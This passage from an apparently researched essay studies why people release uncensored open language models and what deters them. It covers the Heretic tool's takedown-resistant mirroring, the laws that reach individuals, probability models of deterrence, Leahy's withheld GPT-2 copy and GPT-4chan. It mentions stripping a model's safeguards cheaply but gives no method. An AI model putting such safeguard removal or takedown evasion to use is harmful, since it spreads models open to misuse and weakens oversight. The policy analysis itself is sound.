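Weidmann set out the plan in a discussion on the Heretic Project's GitHub page. He opened with a Latin quotation attributed to Giordano Bruno, whom the Roman Inquisition burned for heresy: "Perhaps you pronounce this sentence against me with greater fear than I receive it." He graded each part of the project by how well it could survive a hostile government or company. The source code rated highest because it was on both GitHub and the German site Codeberg, although nobody could yet collaborate through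 Codeberg. The models rated poorly because nearly all were on Hugging Face and only a few people had copied any to the Chinese platform ModelScope. The community also depended on two American services, GitHub and Discord.

The project then opened a chat room on Matrix, a network that no single company runs, and put its official releases on IPFS. IPFS identifies a file by a fingerprint of its contents, so any computer that holds a copy can supply it. Each release of Heretic takes up only 200 to 300 kilobytes, while a small compressed language model of 4 gigabytes is more than 13,000 times as large. The tool is therefore far easier to preserve than the models people make with it, and someone who has the tool can replace a deleted model as long as the original weights are still available.

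One participant urged Weidmann to accept other people's improvements quickly, because if GitHub removed the main project, it would also remove all the linked copies. GitHub had done this to the 403 llama-dl repositories.

These preparations are the closest these cases come to the backlash discussed earlier, in which a penalty makes someone more determined to release, but they are weak evidence of it. Meta's notice led to fewer Llama models on the project's own accounts and more places to get the tool. Weidmann might have created the extra copies anyway, because he was also worried about authoritarian attitudes toward AI in general and told NPR that he was preparing for platforms to remove uncensored models.

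### Which laws reach individuals

Copyright is the law that companies have used in these cases. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a company complains to the site, and the site normally removes the file to protect itself from liability. The uploader can contest the complaint, but then risks a lawsuit. Most uploaders can therefore expect to lose a file, or at worst an account. It also isn't settled whether a model's weights can be copyrighted, as a participant in the discussion of Hartford's model pointed out.

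Most of the new AI safety rules are written for companies that develop the most capable models, not for people who alter published models on home computers. The Massachusetts bill that Anthropic endorsed is an example.

The European Union's AI Act could in principle apply to an individual who provides a general-purpose model. But under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a person who alters a model normally counts as its provider only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing a large model's safeguards for $200 uses far less than that.

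Individuals face more legal risk for what they do with a model than for releasing it. The US Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a real person without consent, including images made with AI. The offense is publishing the images, so someone who only uploads a model that can make them isn't in the same legal position as someone who publishes them.

So far, people who release models have mostly faced small penalties. A producer who ignores a takedown notice might still be deterred by a large fine or a prison sentence. To impose either, a government would need a law that covers individuals, and would then have to identify people who use pseudonyms and may live abroad.

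### When someone else can take over

Stopping one person reduces the supply of models only if nobody else does what that person would have done. Suppose that n people could release a model, and that each does so with probability r, regardless of what the others do. The chance that a particular person doesn't release it is 1 − r. The chance that none of them does is (1 − r)^n, so the chance that at least one does is

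1 − (1 − r)^n

The table compares a group of ten people with one of 1,055, the number of producers that 10a Labs found. The probabilities are invented.

| Chance that each person releases | At least one of 10 releases | At least one of 1,055 releases |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 9.6% | 99.998% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 99.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 65% |

A deterrent that halves each person's probability of releasing a model from 1% to 0.5% roughly halves the chance of a release among ten people but makes almost no difference among 1,055. To bring the larger group's chance down to 9.6%, which is the chance for ten people at 1% each, the deterrent would have to reduce each person's probability to about one in 10,500.

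Deterrence would still reduce the number of copies. If the release rate fell from 1% to 0.5%, about five of the 1,055 people would release the model instead of about ten or eleven. That could matter if casual users give up when they can't find a model quickly, but a determined criminal needs only one copy.

In practice, some releasers are more committed than others, which makes deterrence harder. If one committed person has a 90% chance of releasing a model, a release is at least 90% likely even if everyone else gives up. A penalty usually stops the least committed people first, so it could persuade hundreds of hobbyists to quit and barely change the chance that the public can get the model.

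Releasers also aren't independent of one another. Once someone has published a good version, others may see less point in making their own, or may rush to copy it. Nearly all the producers and redistributors in the 10a Labs count use Hugging Face, so a strict ban there would make releasing harder for all of them at once. If there were a one-in-five chance of something that stopped every releaser, the chance of a release couldn't exceed 80%, however many releasers there were. Weidmann's mirrors were a way to make such a shared failure less likely.

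The number of possible releasers, n, is much smaller for the first release of a costly model. Only a few companies can train one, and they have offices, customers and bank accounts that a court can reach. Deterrence could still fail. If ten companies each had an even chance of publishing a comparable model, the chance that at least one did would be 99.9%. Each company's probability would have to fall below about 7% to make no release the more likely outcome. But a government can realistically pressure ten known companies, unlike a thousand pseudonymous accounts.

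A company can also increase n by accident. If it gives its weights to 500 outside researchers, and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak is about 92%. Meta shared the first LLaMA's weights only with people it approved, but the weights still leaked. Letting researchers use a model on the company's own servers avoids this problem, because they never hold a copy of the weights.

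Three accounts make about half of the compressed copies, so redistribution looks like an easier target than production. 10a Labs argues that changes at a few such accounts would affect availability more than similar action against producers. This is probably right about how convenient models are to get, since mradermacher's servers and request system would take time to replace. In the longer run, roughly a thousand other redistributors could convert the most popular models, which takes little skill, so the loss would mainly affect people who wanted obscure ones.

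Weidmann worried that Heretic itself depended too much on one person. Only he could change the official code, and he wanted to bring in others but feared for the project's quality and security. He has since died, NEWSru.co.il reported. The published versions still work, and because the source code is public, other people can develop it further. One person with 300 kilobytes of storage can keep a copy available, but to keep the tool useful, someone has to adapt it when developers change how they build their models and check that other people's contributions are safe. Far fewer people could do that work than could run the program.

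## What has persuaded releasers to hold back?

The best-documented change of mind dates from June 2019, when Connor Leahy, a computer science student in Munich, decided not to publish a copy of OpenAI's language model GPT-2. OpenAI had announced GPT-2 that February but released only the smallest version. The company worried that people would use the largest to automate spam and fake news, so it planned to publish bigger versions in stages while it studied the risks.

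### Leahy's plan

In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), Leahy announced that he had trained a model with 1.5 billion weights, as many as the largest GPT-2. He had already published two smaller models, and said he would publish this one on July 1 "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to." The project had taken him about 200 hours and cost him 600 to 800 euros, and Google had let him use its computers for free.

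Shevlane's thesis *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which includes interviews with several people involved, describes Leahy's motives for copying GPT-2. He distrusted authority and assumed that OpenAI was "hoarding information" out of greed. OpenAI's secrecy also made copying the model seem cool and likely to attract attention. In a long essay, Leahy argued that a public model might push people to deal with the existing problem of deciding what to trust online, and he asked readers to tell him if he was wrong.

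Leahy also emailed OpenAI, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, its head of policy, and some of GPT-2's developers. Clark was friendly and explained in more detail how people might misuse the model, using Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea as an example. Leahy left the call thinking that release would be more harmful than he had believed, but he still planned to go ahead.

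He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies how to build superintelligent AI safely. Shlegeris conceded that publishing this model wouldn't do much harm. But he worried that developers would one day build far more dangerous systems, and they would need to be able to delay a release without feeling pressure to rush. He saw OpenAI's delay as an early step toward making such delays normal.

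Leahy told Shevlane that he agreed completely. He didn't want to be the "famous case" of the first person to break the norm. Six days after announcing his plan to publish the model, he said he would not publish it.

### Why did he change his mind?

Leahy heard arguments from Clark and then Shlegeris within days of each other, and only Shlegeris's changed his decision. Clark's argument depended on how much harm GPT-2 could do. Shlegeris's was about how researchers should treat a colleague who asks for more time, so it would have applied even if GPT-2 were harmless.

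But the messengers were also different. Leahy greatly admired MIRI, whereas he had suspected OpenAI of greed, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in stopping him. Shlegeris also had the advantage of speaking second, after Leahy had discovered that the people at OpenAI were "just dudes" like him. Clark's respectful tone probably made Leahy more willing to listen, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Leahy still intended to publish after their call.

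Leahy admired MIRI and already cared about the safety of future AI, so Shlegeris only had to show that publishing would damage it. In the formula used earlier, this is like adding a second cause for which the release counts as a loss. Someone who had never thought about superintelligence, or who thought the idea was silly, would be much harder to persuade.

A less flattering explanation is that Leahy's model barely worked, and withholding it on principle may have appealed to him more than publishing it. In an *Addendum*, he compared it with GPT-2 on three standard tests of how well a model predicts text, where lower scores are better. GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, and Leahy's model scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. He thought it was less dangerous than even the smallest GPT-2.

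Leahy said the failure had made him more inclined to publish, since there was little danger left. He decided against it partly because someone might still save computing power by starting from his model to build a better one. He also believed he could easily fix his model's faults, and was "very tempted" to try, but stopped. A working copy would have brought him the attention he had wanted, so I think his stated reasons were probably sincere.

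### The copies that other people published

Leahy's decision made almost no difference to the supply of models. Eleven weeks after his first post, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, published a copy with 1.5 billion weights that performed nearly as well as the original. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modeling. They estimated that the computing for training cost about $50,000, and argued that if they could do it, an "overwhelming number" of others could too. They also thought researchers needed such models to detect text from similar models.

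OpenAI didn't try to dissuade the students. They had emailed some of GPT-2's developers for technical advice but got no reply, and they never contacted OpenAI's policy team. Google provided free computing for this project as well. According to Shevlane, Google's staff asked the students to release the model quietly because Leahy's project had attracted too much attention. Nobody knows whether Shlegeris's argument would have persuaded the students.

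In September a team at Salesforce published CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion weights that gave users more control over what it wrote, for example by letting them ask for text in the style of a Reddit forum about conspiracy theories. The team evidently took the risks seriously but still decided to publish. They had discussed the ethics at length and consulted the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, though not OpenAI. They asked users not to promote violence or hatred with the model, but admitted that the request had no legal force.

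Others followed OpenAI for a while without agreeing with it. Rowan Zellers, the lead author of Grover, a model for writing and detecting fake news, wasn't worried about publishing his largest version, but he delayed it because some colleagues saw such models as dangerous and he didn't want to "rub people the wrong way". Until then, he gave the weights to researchers who emailed him, after looking up their names on Google. He published them in September, when several similar models were already available. Nvidia published the code for a model with 8.3 billion weights but not the weights themselves, which an OpenAI employee attributed to fear of bad publicity.

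IFLScience reported in August that OpenAI knew of at least five copies of GPT-2. OpenAI released the largest version itself in November, and one of its employees admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

### Leahy's later case for release

In July 2020 Leahy, the most famous person to have held back a model, co-founded EleutherAI to recreate OpenAI's GPT-3 as an open model. By early 2022 he had helped the group release several models, including some much stronger than the one he had held back. One of these, GPT-NeoX-20B, was for a time the largest open source language model in the world.

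EleutherAI argued in a blog post that safety researchers need to examine the insides of large models, and that few of them could afford to train one. The group also claimed that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper describing it, because the paper showed how simple such a model was to build. It expected the most dangerous 1% of bad actors to cause nearly all the harm, and thought that well-funded ones could train their own models. It therefore called keeping the technology from bad actors "futile". Leahy told VentureBeat that convincing digital content would inevitably keep getting cheaper, whether or not his group released a model.

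The percentages are guesses, and the argument shares a weakness with Howard's case for wide access in that it barely accounts for criminals who couldn't afford to train a model themselves.

EleutherAI's position only partly reverses what Leahy decided in 2019. The group had discussed the risks at length, and it said it would not publish a model with a quadrillion weights because nobody could know what such a system might do. Leahy later told an interviewer that releasing GPT-J, one of the group's models, might have been a mistake, though he didn't think it was. Shlegeris had persuaded him that some models call for caution, but he could still decide that EleutherAI's didn't. By 2026, according to the Wikipedia article *Connor Leahy*, he was US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligence.

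### What deepfake developers refused to do

For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed 11 people who built, supported or used an open source tool for making deepfakes, videos that replace one person's face with another's. They cite a 2019 estimate that 96% of deepfakes online were pornography made without the subject's consent. They chose this project because its leaders had publicly opposed such uses, so its members were probably more scrupulous than most people in the field.

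The leaders refused to help anyone make pornography and banned users who asked. One explained that they couldn't stop people from using the software but could withhold advice. Members easily reconciled this limit with open source principles because it restricted only how the developers spent their own time.

The leaders were much less willing to restrict the software. They considered a filter to block pornography and a watermark to identify fakes, but decided that anyone could remove them from open source code. They also feared that users would move to a copy of the project with no ethical rules. Another participant pointed out that many abusers only want the finished video and wouldn't know how to remove a filter. The leaders seem to have treated a safeguard that skilled people could defeat as useless.

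Two beliefs made the developers feel less responsible. The first was the purist doctrine that users may run a program for any purpose. A leader lamented that the project's license gave him no control over misuse, although he had helped to choose it. The second was that deepfakes were inevitable. One leader thought someone had probably used the tool to try to influence an election, but said they would otherwise have used a competitor's. Another sometimes learned from crash reports that people were making pornography, and overlooked it because the reports helped him improve the software.

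Penalties also encouraged the project's good behavior. Google had removed it from search results, and GitHub had hidden it behind a login page. One leader said the project's public statement on ethics was a response to these penalties, and GitHub required a code of conduct before it would remove the login page. He also said he wouldn't feel particularly bad if someone misused the tool, but would be bothered if an offensive video went viral with the project's name attached. People may adopt a limit to protect their reputation even when they feel little responsibility for the harm.

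### Does one release make a difference?

The members of r/LocalLLaMA who said there will always be bad actors held a similar belief, and Lee and colleagues found that these members saw little risk in letting people alter models freely. More evidence of misuse is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks the misuse would happen anyway.

The belief is often nearly true when many copies already exist, but a release can still make a model available sooner or to less determined people. One leader of the deepfake project said he aimed to make a difficult area of computer science as accessible as possible. If he succeeded, the people he helped must have included some abusers who couldn't have made deepfakes otherwise.

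The belief that someone else will publish a model anyway can also be self-fulfilling, because it gives each person who holds it a reason to publish. Suppose ten people could publish a model. One of them, Anna, values publishing it at 1 and the harm of the public having it at 10. She expects each of the other nine to publish independently with a probability of 50%. The chance that none of them does is 0.5^9, or about 0.2%, so her own release adds an expected harm of only about 0.02. This is less than the value she places on publishing, so she publishes.

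Now suppose she expects each of the others to publish with a probability of only 10%. The chance that none of them does is 0.9^9, or about 39%. Her release would add an expected harm of 3.9, which is more than the benefit, so she holds back. (The numbers are invented.)

Anna cares equally about harm in both cases, and only her expectations of other people have changed. If all ten expect the others to publish, all ten publish and turn out to be right. A norm of caution could lower those expectations, and then evidence of harm would again affect their decisions. Zellers's behavior fits this account, since he delayed his model while he thought colleagues might object and released it once others had published theirs. But such norms depend on people knowing and caring about one another's opinions, which is more likely among a few research teams than among a thousand pseudonymous accounts.

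### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, released a video about GPT-4chan, a model he had trained on more than three million threads from a notoriously racist section of the forum 4chan. He had used it to run a bot that wrote over 30,000 posts there and had put the weights on Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2022), Kilcher warned that the model was "quite vile" but defended the experiment because it had started a discussion about how people interact with bots.

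On the model's page, KCramer asked in *Decision to Post* why Kilcher had let the model post without any filter. A doctor who researches safety added that the model should not be freely available, and suggested making people register and describe their research first, as they must for some medical data. Kilcher replied by asking for one concrete harm that the model made possible but GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words did not. He used the same argument as the deepfake developers, and it shifted the burden of proof to his critics.

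Hugging Face was easier to persuade. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, called the bot "pretty bad and inappropriate" but said the company would keep the model, partly because it might help researchers study toxic text. The company required clear warnings and stopped visitors from trying the model on its page. Commenters objected that the main danger came from people who downloaded the weights and generated posts in bulk, and that people had already downloaded the model more than a thousand times. Hugging Face then quickly released a feature for restricting access and applied it to GPT-4chan.

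By then, a user called Aspie96 had copied the model to the Internet Archive and its other files to GitHub. Aspie96 thought the model should be allowed, but objected when another user tried to make the dispute political. The critics had changed the host's policy, but the model was still in circulation.

On June 21, Stanford professors Percy Liang and Rob Reich circulated a statement condemning Kilcher's deployment of the bot. The Gradient (2022) reports that hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed it. Google scientist Dustin Tran also opposed unrestricted deployment but thought a letter against one independent researcher seemed like "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour", as quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*.

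The statement came too late to prevent the posts. It may have mainly affected other researchers, who learned what colleagues would think of a similar stunt. The doctor's suggestion was more likely to change something, because it was specific and Hugging Face had already accepted some responsibility for what it hosted.

### Whom do releasers listen to?

In *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models* (2023), Hartford accused his human critics of "shrill demagoguery" and asked GPT-4 to argue against his essay instead. The rebuttal included the risk of misuse, for example by a hate group that wanted a model, and the objection that his toaster comparison was flawed because AI can affect the rest of society. Hartford found validity on both sides but called his own argument "stronger and, of course, correct". He then had GPT-4 write a reply in favor of the essay.

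GPT-4's arguments were a poor test of whether criticism could change Hartford's mind. They were general, and he had probably heard most of them. They didn't identify anyone his models had hurt or include a request that he do anything differently. GPT-4 also produced arguments for either side on request. Hartford's complaint about tone may have been an excuse, but hostile critics gave him an easy way to avoid their strongest points. Shlegeris had avoided this problem with Leahy by conceding at the start that part of the case for caution was weak.

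Releasers may listen most to people who use and admire their work, and those people often want more releases. Lee and colleagues describe two developers on r/LocalLLaMA who at first kept their code private, one for a voice assistant and the other for a phone app that runs language models. Both published it after members showed strong interest. Their software wasn't dangerous, but someone deciding whether to publish a risky model would get the same encouragement.

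An alarming event might persuade releasers more than any argument. The PHP flaws of October 2026 gave people who supply unrestricted models a reason to pause, but Abliteration launched a cheaper model instead. The company was trying to win customers, so hobbyists' reactions would be better evidence about people who release models on principle.

### People who never publish

Leahy became a famous example because he announced his plan before he abandoned it. Someone who trains a model, has second thoughts and deletes it usually leaves no public record. Outsiders know that EleutherAI kept some research secret only because Leahy later said so. He said it had withheld at least two discoveries that would make models more capable, one of which was that a model reasons better if it writes out its steps.

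Counting public changes of mind could badly underestimate how often people hold back. Suppose 100 people consider publishing a model. Thirty quietly decide not to, one announces a change of mind, and 69 publish. An observer who sees only the last two groups will conclude that one person in 70 held back, when 31 in 100 did.

Some of the thirty would have lost interest, run out of money or feared embarrassment rather than been persuaded by an argument. Many producers published one uncensored model and stopped. Their reasons are also uncertain, though a few may have come to regret it. Researchers could learn more by interviewing people who trained a model and kept it private, and by asking producers who stopped whether anyone had talked to them first.
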